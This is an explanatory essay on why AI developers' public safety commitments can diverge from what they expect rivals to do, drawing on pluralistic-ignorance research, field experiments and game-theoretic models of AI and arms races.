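# AI developers' public safety commitments and their private expectations of rivals

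## How a public pledge and a private expectation can differ

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to take or avoid a stated action in order to reduce the risk from its systems. Developers have promised to test their models before release, to secure them against theft, and in some cases to withhold a model that looks too dangerous. Most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable yet trained. These companies also compete for customers, investors and researchers, and many of the people who run them doubt that their rivals would hold back. A developer can therefore make a public promise while privately expecting its rivals to act in ways that make the promise hard to keep.

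Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models, as does xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind and publish many of their models for anyone to download.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, who wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The next day Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs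 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Soon afterwards OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own.

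These people openly wanted the option to go slower. But the signatories did not offer to slow down first, and the companies kept releasing stronger models. Psychologists and economists have several names for what might have kept the companies from acting on this widely shared wish.

### What people think, and what they think of others

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about an issue itself, such as whether AI development should slow. A second-order belief is what that person thinks others believe or will do, and it can be wrong even when the first-order belief is right. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, expressed both in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Gao thought the world had to coordinate a slowdown, a first-order belief, because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", a second-order belief.

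Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. Floyd Allport, an American social psychologist, described the illusion in 1924 and named it in a 1931 book with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed college students and found that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. Dale Miller points out in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) that these tolerant students mistakenly believed they were in the minority.

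Pluralistic ignorance can occur only in a group, so one executive misreading one rival is not an example. The members' mistakes about each other must run in the same direction overall, so that their average guess about the group differs from what the members on average think. This is easily confused with false consensus, the habit of assuming that other people resemble oneself more than they do. An executive who would happily race, and who assumes for that reason that everyone else would, is showing false consensus. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others, and those guesses can also be wrong on average, so both can occur in the same group.

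The standard illustration is a 1993 study of student drinking at Princeton by Deborah Prentice and Miller. They asked students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students in all four class years rated themselves, on average, as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. They also thought opinion was more uniform than it was. Over a semester, the men shifted their own attitudes toward the norm they had imagined, while the women did not. Students who believed their views differed from their peers' showed signs of alienation from the university, although the difference was largely imagined.

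Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether correcting the error would change behaviour. They asked new students the two questions at the start of their first term, on a scale from 1 to 11. The students they later followed up gave 6.98 for their own comfort and guessed 7.76 for the average student's. Some groups then discussed pluralistic ignorance, with a facilitator describing the earlier findings, while others discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students from the pluralistic-ignorance discussions reported having 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

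That difference is large, but it only just reached statistical significance and relies on self-reports from 143 students. By the follow-up, the gap between students' own comfort with drinking and their estimate of others' comfort had narrowed, but Schroeder and Prentice found no sign that it had narrowed more among those who had learned about the error. They concluded that the discussion had reduced the pressure to conform, because students now knew that support for heavy drinking was less than universal, even if their estimate of the average student was no different from anyone else's. Corrections do not always work this well. When Geiger et al. (2025) told people about the actual public consensus on climate change, it had little effect beyond slightly increasing their willingness to speak up.

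Miller's review describes two ways in which a group can misread itself. In a large group, people see only some of the members, who may be untypical. Researchers who studied prisons found that the most hard-line guards and inmates tended to make themselves spokesmen, so both groups overestimated how hostile their own side was to the other. In a small group, everybody can watch everybody else, but the behaviour itself misleads them. Witnesses to an emergency, for example, stay outwardly calm for fear of looking foolish, and each assumes that the others' calm is real while knowing that their own is feigned.

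Miller gives another case that is closer to that of the AI companies. Shelton and Richeson (2005) found that Black and white students both wanted more contact with each other, but each group attributed its own hesitation to fear of rejection and the other group's to lack of interest. Managers at an AI company might reason the same way. They know they rushed out a model because a competitor was about to release one, but they may attribute the competitor's release to plain ambition. This is conjecture about the companies, but it shows how rivals could watch each other closely and still misjudge each other's motives.

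### Saying what one does not think

Some of the misleading behaviour is deliberate. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987 for misrepresenting one's preferences under perceived public pressure, and developed the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). It goes further than keeping quiet, because the person expresses a preference they do not hold. When enough members of a group do this, the group may end up in a state of pluralistic ignorance.

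Kuran argued that people differ in how many others must speak honestly before they will, and that publicly expressed opinion can therefore change very suddenly. Suppose that ten researchers at a company privately favour a slowdown. The first will say so alone, the second will say so once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second researcher also waits for two colleagues, the first speaks and nobody follows. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but an observer would report unanimity in one and a lone dissenter in the other.

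AI developers could falsify their views in either direction. An executive may hide doubts about speed from investors, or an appetite for speed from regulators and worried staff. The drinking studies are an imperfect guide here because the visible norm at Princeton was risky and private opinion was more cautious, whereas the leaders of the AI companies have publicly professed caution since at least May 2023. That month, TIME reported, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anyone who still believes that a rival's chief executive does not care about the danger has probably heard that executive say otherwise and discounted it.

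Besides seeking publicity, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety wanted its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) "to create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. These extra layers matter when people have to act together. Suppose OpenAI learns in confidence that Anthropic would slow down if it could count on OpenAI to do the same, and Anthropic learns the same about OpenAI, but neither knows what the other has learned. OpenAI's managers may still reason that Anthropic, uncertain about them, will keep racing to protect itself, and that they therefore have to race as well.

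A public signature removes some of that doubt about a signatory's opinions, but much less about their conduct. The 2023 statement named a priority and committed nobody to any action, so a reader could believe every signature was sincere and still not know what a signatory would do when a competitor was about to pull ahead.

### What rivals want and what they will do

Schroeder and Prentice distinguished what students approve of, which psychologists call an injunctive norm, from what students do, which they call a descriptive norm. The Princeton students misjudged how much their peers approved of drinking. Other researchers had found that students also overestimate how much their peers drink, but a student could make either mistake without the other.

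The distinction between what people want and what they will do also matters for AI developers, and people tend to blur it. Someone at Anthropic might think that people at OpenAI are keen to race when most of them dread it. Or they might know what people at OpenAI want but wrongly expect them to break an agreement. They could also be right about both and expect reluctant people to race.

A company deciding whether to slow down needs to predict what its rivals will do. What they want matters mainly as evidence for that prediction, and it can be poor evidence. A survey showing that nine in ten researchers at every company favoured a slower pace would correct a mistake about what rivals want, but might not change predictions of what they will do. After July 2026, nobody in the industry could easily claim that concern was confined to their own company, and the remaining doubts were mostly about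 what rivals would do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", a prediction about China's actions that leaves open what anyone in Beijing would prefer.

### Three explanations

Unsafe practice can persist among people who profess the same concern for safety in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

One possible reason for the difference is that developers' leaders misjudge their rivals. They would prefer to be careful, but they race because they wrongly believe that leaders elsewhere don't share that preference. If so, better information is a large part of the solution. Surveys, open letters and conversations between companies could change practice without any new law, provided that learning what rivals want also changes what leaders expect them to do.

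A pledge and an expectation can also differ because of competitive pressure, meaning the loss that a developer expects if it takes a precaution that its rivals do not. This can happen even if nobody is mistaken about anything. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in another comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, wrote that competition by default rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. If Wolfe is right, telling the companies more about each other's good intentions will achieve little, and someone has to change the incentives to race.

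The remaining explanation is that the pledges were never firm. A company may promise something it does not intend to do or, perhaps more often, word a promise loosely enough that it can decide later what the promise required. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made the first, harsher charge, writing that technology companies have a long history of sending one message in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responded, according to Axios, that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

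All three explanations can be true at once, for different companies or even for different people in the same company. Developers' conduct alone will rarely show which one applies, because in each case they profess concern and then race. Telling the explanations apart requires some measure of what developers expect of one another.

### Two developers, with numbers

A small example shows when a mistaken belief alone can cause a race. Two developers each choose whether to Hold (keep a safety commitment and accept the delay) or Race. The numbers below show each outcome's value to the developer making the choice, counting profit, prestige and its share of any disaster.

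| | The rival holds | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 in version A, 5 in version B | 2 |

Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that the rival will hold. Holding is worth 4p on average, because it yields 4 if the rival holds and nothing otherwise. In version A, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average. Holding is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

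In version A, a developer that gives its rival an 80 percent chance of holding should hold too, since holding is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. A developer that puts the chance at 50 percent should race, for 2.5 against 2. Suppose both would hold if they trusted each other, but each puts the chance at 50 percent. Both race and get 2, when they could have had 4. Each has also now watched the other race, and will take this as proof that it was right to be suspicious. Version A is what economists call an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will. The misjudged-opinion explanation fits version A because a false belief about the rival is enough to cause the race, and correcting that belief could end it.

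Version B changes only the payoff for racing alone, which is now 5. Racing is therefore worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, while holding is worth 4p. The two would be equal only if p were 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a developer that is certain its rival will hold does better by racing, which pays 5 rather than 4, so correcting its beliefs about the rival would not change its best choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated.

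The two versions are points on one scale, set by t, the payoff from racing alone. When t is below 4, a developer will hold only if its confidence that its rival will hold is at least 2/(6 − t). That threshold is 2/3 when t is 3 and 0.8 when t is 3.5. It reaches certainty when t is 4, the value of holding together, and above that no level of confidence is enough. A higher payoff from holding alone would also lower the threshold. If the lone holder in version A got 1 instead of 0, the required confidence would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

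Axios called the situation of July 2026 a classic prisoner's dilemma, reasoning that a joint slowdown might reduce the danger from AI, while a company or country that held back by itself could lose the race. That description fits version A just as well. In both versions, holding together is better than racing together, and holding alone is the worst outcome. The versions differ only in whether a developer would still want to race if it were sure its rival was holding, which the description doesn't cover.

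The evidence is mixed on whether an AI developer gains by racing ahead of its rivals. Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, which suggests a very large prize for whoever pulls ahead. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Someone who believes that may see little to gain from racing alone, since a catastrophe would kill the winner too. Two directors of one company could read the same reports and reasonably disagree about whether racing would benefit them.

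In version A, a developer's promise to hold does little to raise its rival's confidence. A developer that secretly means to race gets 3 if its rival holds and only 2 if its rival races, so it also wants its rival to believe it will hold. Honest and dishonest developers therefore have the same reason to make the promise, and the rival learns little from hearing it. Such a promise is cheap talk, a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't bind them. A rival learns more from a pledge when breaking it would seriously hurt the company, or when outsiders can check whether the company is keeping it.

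An insincere developer has different payoffs. It may think the danger is slight, and value holding together at 1 and racing together at 2. Such a developer will never hold willingly, and it has a reason to resist any enforceable agreement. A developer in version B has good reason to want such an agreement, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 4. Bores' complaint about lobbying therefore bears more directly on sincerity than a complaint about fast releases would, because all the explanations predict fast releases. But it is far from conclusive, since a company can oppose one audit bill and still want some other binding arrangement, particularly one that also covers its competitors abroad.

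The example has only two players and omits, among other things, the private information that real developers have about their own progress. Suppose instead that a developer faces four rivals, with the payoffs of version A, and that holding benefits the developer only if all four rivals hold too. The developer still needs at least a 2/3 chance that they all will. If the rivals decide independently and each holds with probability q, then q⁴ must be at least 2/3, so q must be at least about 0.90. Four rivals who are each 80 percent likely to hold give only a 41 percent chance that all of them will.

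A single doubtful rival can therefore make racing the better choice. If three of the four were certain to hold and the last had a 50 percent chance of racing, the chance that all four would hold would be only 50 percent, and the developer should race. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the one company conspicuously missing from the signatures on the July statement, and Bessent's remark shows how readily China becomes the doubtful rival in American arguments. Holding is easier to justify if the rivals' decisions are linked. If all four were sure to act together, because each could see what the others were doing and had agreed to respond in kind, a 2/3 chance that the group would hold would again be enough.

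## Field experiments on misjudged opinion

In version A of the two-developer example, a mistaken belief about a rival was enough to cause a race, and correcting that belief could have ended it. Researchers have tried similar corrections with husbands, donors and protesters. One of the best-documented cases, from Saudi Arabia, shows how much evidence it takes to establish that a group has misjudged its own members' opinions.

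### Husbands in Riyadh

Few Saudi women worked outside the home in 2017, and husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives did. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked whether husbands were keeping their wives from working because they overestimated other men's disapproval. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the 29 others.

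To get honest answers, the researchers presented the study as a general survey about the labour market, turned every other chair around so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen, and never linked full names to answers. Each man stated on his phone whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many of the other 29 agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

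Overall, 87 percent of the men agreed with the statement, but on average they guessed that 63 percent did. Almost three-quarters of them underestimated the level of agreement in their own session, even though they were guessing about neighbours.

A random half of the men then saw charts of how everyone in their session had answered. Next, all the men chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service, which would send weekly listings of jobs outside the home. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men to ask what had happened since and got usable answers from 381.

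| | Men who saw no charts | Men who saw the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The counts in the later rows are small: 11 wives had interviewed in one group and 2 in the other, and 18 were working outside the home compared with 14. These counts also come from what husbands told an interviewer. The correction changed what couples tried to do, but the experiment was too small to show whether it changed how many women had jobs.

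If the charts worked by correcting underestimates, they should have raised sign-ups only among men who had guessed too low. Among men who had guessed too low or exactly right, sign-ups rose from 21.4 to 33.5 percent. Among those who had guessed too high, sign-ups went from 30.9 to 28.2 percent, which could easily be chance. This is the expected pattern, although the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant. The charts might also have persuaded some men that women should work, and the researchers did not ask for their opinions again. But the effect was about the same size among men who had supported women's work from the start.

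The men may also have told researchers what sounded modern rather than what they believed. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. In a list experiment, one group sees a list of policy positions and reports only how many they support. A second group does the same with one sensitive item added to the list. If the first group supports 2.1 positions on average and the second 2.9, about 80 percent must support the added item, though no individual has revealed a view on it. The survey's list experiment estimated support for women's work at 80 percent, compared with 82 percent among men who answered the question directly.

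In another experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Telling some of them about the 82 percent figure raised the share choosing the mall job from 18 percent to about 33 percent.

The error seems to have persisted because men didn't talk about the subject. Those who often discussed it with male friends and relatives made very small errors on average, while those who rarely did made large ones. The error may also be quite specific to the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely reproduced the original underestimate but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. Likewise, evidence that AI executives misjudge each other's fear of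 catastrophe would not show that they also misjudge each other's views on outside audits.

### Silence on company boards

Outside directors sit on a company's board without working for the company, and are supposed to judge its strategy independently. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of more than 200 midsized public corporations for a 2005 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that when a company was performing badly, outside directors were likely to keep their doubts to themselves if the other directors were not expressing any. The other directors then stayed silent too, and the board persisted with a poor strategy.

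The magazine gave the example of a small nonprofit in Denver that was campaigning to legalise needle exchange. One board member wanted to start exchanging needles illegally. Mary Seawell, the vice president, sat through months of meetings on the plan believing that she was the only one who opposed it. When she finally voiced her objection, several others quickly agreed.

Westphal and Bednar found that this silence was most likely on boards whose members had few friendships with each other and differed in gender, education and work background. That surprised Benoît Monin, a social psychologist at Stanford, because people usually blame a board's silence on its members being too close. The result fits the Saudi finding that men who talked about women's work judged each other's opinions more accurately.

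The board study is weaker evidence than the Riyadh experiment. Westphal and Bednar did not pick boards at random and tell them what their members privately thought, so the silent boards may have differed from the outspoken ones in other ways that also affected strategy. A director might also know that colleagues have doubts and stay quiet to avoid a fight with the chief executive. Westphal's suggested remedy, in which directors write down the pros and cons of a strategy anonymously and the leader reads them out to everyone, is close to the experiment that would settle the question.

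### When the cost remains

A husband in Riyadh who learned that his neighbours approved of women working outside the home needed nothing more from them before letting his wife work. Acting on climate change is different because the person who acts makes a sacrifice while everyone shares the benefit, and learning that others approve doesn't reduce that sacrifice.

In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,000 American adults in spring 2021. They asked each to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, and carried out the choices of a few picked at random. Of the respondents, 79 percent thought that Americans should try to fight global warming, but the average respondent guessed that only 61 percent did. That 18-point error is not much smaller than the one in Riyadh.

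Correcting this misperception had a modest effect on donations. In the survey's second wave of 6,000 respondents, telling people the 79 percent figure raised their donations by $16, or 6.3 percent. Telling them instead that 62 percent of Americans tried to fight global warming raised donations by $12, or 4.7 percent. People who received no information must therefore have given about $255 on average, so most of the giving did not depend on the correction.

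The correction also worked best on people who were sceptical about climate change. The simplest account of pluralistic ignorance, in which learning the truth frees people to do what they already privately wanted, doesn't easily explain this, because many of the sceptics probably hadn't wanted to donate. Andre and colleagues tentatively suggest that these respondents cared more about the values of their own community and so gave more weight to news about it.

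A correction can also backfire. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied more than 1,200 students at a Hong Kong university before the annual pro-democracy march on July 1. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to join and how many classmates they expected to join. The day before, they told a random subset how many classmates were planning to go. Students who learned they had guessed too low now expected a bigger march and became less likely to join it, while those who learned they had guessed too high expected a smaller one and became more likely to go.

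Economists call this strategic substitutability, meaning that each person does less when they expect others to do more. A student might reason that a large march doesn't need one more person. Cantoni and colleagues also found signs that students expected a larger march to raise the risk of a crackdown, and that some wanted to show their commitment by attending a small one. They warn that the result may be specific to a long-running movement in a place that still protected basic rights, and that expecting a larger turnout could make people more likely to join a single decisive protest against a dictator. The result is unlikely to be explained by students trying to please the experimenters, since those students would have been more likely to attend when they expected others to.

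Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers on what people believe about other people, including the Saudi and Hong Kong experiments. Telling people the truth generally corrected their beliefs. It sometimes changed their behaviour too, but large changes mostly appeared in studies that measured behaviour immediately after the correction. The effect on wives' job applications months after the Saudi experiment is therefore stronger than the usual result. Bursztyn and Yang add that most of the studies cannot separate pluralistic ignorance from stereotyping or wishful thinking, which can produce similar errors.

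### How beliefs fall behind opinions

Psychologists usually explain pluralistic ignorance by silence, lies or misread behaviour. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model in which it can arise even when everyone speaks honestly. Each person in the model can support a new norm (x = 1), support the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0). Each has a private attitude y, between −1 and 1, and a second-order belief z about the average attitude in the group. People choose the action with the highest value of

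u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂zx

Here b is the practical benefit of the new norm and c is what a person loses by taking either side. The weight k₁ is how much people care about acting on their own attitude, and k₂ is how much they care about what they think others want. Silence is always worth 0. In what Gelfand and her co-authors call a tight culture, where norms are strict and dissent has serious consequences, k₂ is large and k₁ is small. In a loose culture, people give more weight to their own attitudes.

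Suppose b = 0, c = 0.2, and a researcher moderately favours slowing AI development (y = 0.6) but thinks colleagues lean against it (z = −0.5). In a loose workplace (k₁ = 0.8, k₂ = 0.2), arguing for a slowdown is worth −0.2 + 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.18, so the researcher speaks. If both weights are 0.5, arguing for a slowdown is worth −0.15 and arguing for speed is worth −0.25, so the researcher stays silent. In a tight workplace (k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.8), arguing for speed is worth 0.08, so the researcher publicly supports a policy they oppose. The researcher's opinions are the same in all three workplaces, but a colleague could learn them only in the loose one.

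After each round, people's attitudes shift towards what they did, what others did and whatever brings a benefit. Their beliefs about the group shift towards their own attitudes and the behaviour they observe. When a new norm begins to spread, only a few people have changed their behaviour, so the average barely moves and the rest see little reason to update their beliefs about the group. Private opinion therefore changes faster than people's beliefs about it, and the gap closes only as more people visibly change their behaviour.

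In simulations of 10,000 people, the gap in loose cultures rose quickly to a high peak and then fell, while in tight cultures it grew more slowly and lasted longer. It eventually vanished in both. Two surveys of the same group at different times could therefore give opposite results on whether its members misjudge each other. Gavrilets and colleagues recommend making it safer to speak in tight cultures, through anonymity or legal protection, and publicising the benefits of the new norm in loose ones.

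They based the formulas linking strictness to these weights on theory rather than data. The model also leaves out media that amplify extreme voices and social circles that give people a skewed sample of opinion. Still, it offers a reason to expect some misjudgement in the AI industry even if everyone is honest. If private opinion inside the companies moved quickly towards caution before July 2026, beliefs about that opinion may have lagged for a while.

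### From neighbours to rival developers

Showing that Leo Gao was wrong to think no actor would stop unilaterally would require comparing his belief with what the others would do. The July 2026 statement cannot settle this because its signatories chose to sign and spoke publicly, whereas the Riyadh researchers collected anonymous answers from everyone in the room.

The greatest difficulty in applying the Saudi result to AI developers is that the men were worried about approval itself. If 25 of a man's 29 neighbours approve of his wife working, he has little stigma to fear, whatever those neighbours decide about their own wives. When a developer holds back, it worries about losing customers and investors to a rival that races, and it would lose them even if the rival's executives regretted racing.

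The stakes in these experiments were also much lower than those AI developers face. Husbands who signed up for the job service gave up a $5 gift card, and the American donors were dividing money that the researchers had given them. People who act on a corrected belief under those conditions might not do so if their company could lose its lead.

The size of the group also matters. One hostile neighbour among 29 makes little difference to a husband, so correcting his view of the average is enough. For a developer with only a handful of rivals, the average rival matters less than the one most likely to race. Bursztyn and Yang found that people make much larger errors about groups they don't belong to, which suggests that developers misjudge their rivals more than their own colleagues, and American developers may misjudge Chinese ones most of all. But the error could run in either direction,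 and if developers currently trust their rivals too much, correcting their beliefs would speed up the race.

Secrecy makes any correction harder to believe. The men in Riyadh could trust the charts because the answers were anonymous, came from people in the same room and were only minutes old. An AI developer may promise to keep its safety commitments without meaning it, and rivals cannot easily see what it is training.

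The Hong Kong result suggests that reassurance could do harm. Suppose that in version B of the two-developer example, where racing alone pays 5, one careful developer is enough to prevent most disasters, so that holding alone pays 3 instead of 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds, holding is now worth 3 + p and racing is worth 2 + 3p. The developer should hold only when p is at most 1/2. If it learned that its rival was more careful than it had thought, and raised its estimate of p from 0.4 to 0.6, it would switch from holding to racing. Nobody knows whether real developers face payoffs like these, but a company that left safety research to its competitors would be acting this way.

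The field studies apply more directly inside a single company. Employees and directors care what their colleagues think of them, and speaking up would hurt them much less than a slowdown would hurt the company. The directors of an AI company could try Westphal's anonymous exercise at their next meeting without any rival's cooperation.

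## Mathematical models of an AI race

In the experiments with husbands and donors, people started out wrong about one another. Game theorists have instead modeled rivals who reason correctly from whatever they know. Their models suggest that a dangerous race can start without anyone making a mistake, and that learning more about a rival sometimes makes the race worse.

### Giving up safety to win

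*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

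Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that none of n teams knows any capabilities, including its own. They all choose the same safety, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. It also costs the team ε/n, the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway.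 The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams choose more safety, so the danger arises when a weak team wins, which happens only when all the others are weaker still. If all capabilities are public, the leader considers only its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and chooses s = Δ/e.

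If two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 2 have capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, and each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety of 0.65 and the risk of disaster is 35 percent. If both capabilities are public, the runner-up can drop every precaution without being worse off, because it gets 0 from a rival's success. The leader must then cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which doubles the risk to 70 percent. Disclosure would reduce the risk if the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.4, because the leader could choose complete safety instead of 0.9 and still stay ahead.

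On average, the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in lopsided ones. The table gives the average risk of disaster, still with enmity 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The ranking can reverse when teams are less hostile. With two teams and both enmity and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when capabilities are private and 67 percent when they are public. Complete ignorance is always the safest case. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that constantly tests its own models is no longer in that position, so the useful comparison today is between private and public capabilities.

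### When disclosure helps

The best score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. Each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety, but the first state now wins with probability

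1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how much a lead affects who wins the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 2 and 88 percent of the time at m = 20.

Suppose two states know that they are exactly level, both choose safety s, and enmity is 0.9. If one state cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth 0.9s more than losing. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2 through extra risk. These effects balance at s = 2/(0.9m), capped at 1, so both states choose complete safety at m = 2, a safety of 0.44 at m = 5, and 0.11 at m = 20. Rivals who know they are level can therefore still be careful if luck matters enough.

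Emery-Xu and colleagues solved the model for unknown, private and public capabilities. States that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. Whether public capabilities are safer than private ones depends on m. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, disclosure reduces the risk when m is below about 6 and increases it when m is higher. When m is low, luck largely decides the race, and disclosure does more good than harm because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking desperate risks. When m is high, the race is decisive, and close rivals who can see each other's capabilities give up almost all their safety.

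They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A false belief about a rival helped drive this race. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so correcting the belief did not end the build-up.

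Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend disclosure for novel technologies, where progress is uncertain, and think secrecy is safer in the last stages of a race or in a well-established field. AI is hard to classify. Each new model mostly builds on methods the developers already know, which suggests a decisive race, but no developer has yet won outright and put its rivals out of business. Both mathematical models also concern the disclosure of capability, and a company could let outsiders check its precautions without revealing how strong its unreleased models are.

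The states in the model agree on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners merely because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive, even if it doesn't itself. The race would then result from a second-order belief, which could be false.

### How a few aggressive rivals can start a race

The teams and states in these models choose how careful to be, but they can't decline to race. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) lets each of two countries choose whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains a small amount g if the other doesn't build. A country that doesn't build while the other does loses d, which is more than any country's cost of building.

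A country whose cost is below g will build whatever the other does. Every other country would rather that nobody built, but would build if it were sure that its rival was going to, as in the assurance game of the two-developer example. If p is the probability that the rival builds, a country should build when

c < (1 − p)g + pd

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with g = 0.1 and d = 20. Only the 1 percent of countries with a cost below 0.1 are determined to build. But each country knows that its rival might be one of them, so p is at least 0.01. Building is then better for any country with a cost below about 0.3, which is 3 percent of them. When countries expect 3 percent to build, the threshold rises to 0.7 and 7 percent build. The share then rises to 15, 31 and 62 percent, until every country builds.

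In this example, 99 percent of countries wanted nobody to build, and all of them knew it. If the countries were AI developers deciding whether to race, they would learn nothing new from a survey showing that 99 percent of them preferred restraint. Each would race because it correctly expected the others to, and the others would expect the same of it.

Baliga and Sjöström show that the chain runs to the end when F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of countries with a cost below c. It can stop early if low costs are rare. If F(c) = (c/10)², for example, just one country in 10,000 is determined to build, the threshold moves only from 0.1 to 0.102, and the chain stops. All the countries could still build if they all expected it, but the few determined ones would no longer force the others to.

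The chain also depends on each side being uncertain about the other. In the original example, if one country's cost became common knowledge, both countries could hold back about 96 percent of the time. By this logic, a single developer that fully revealed its motives to its rivals could do more good than many developers announcing general support for safety.

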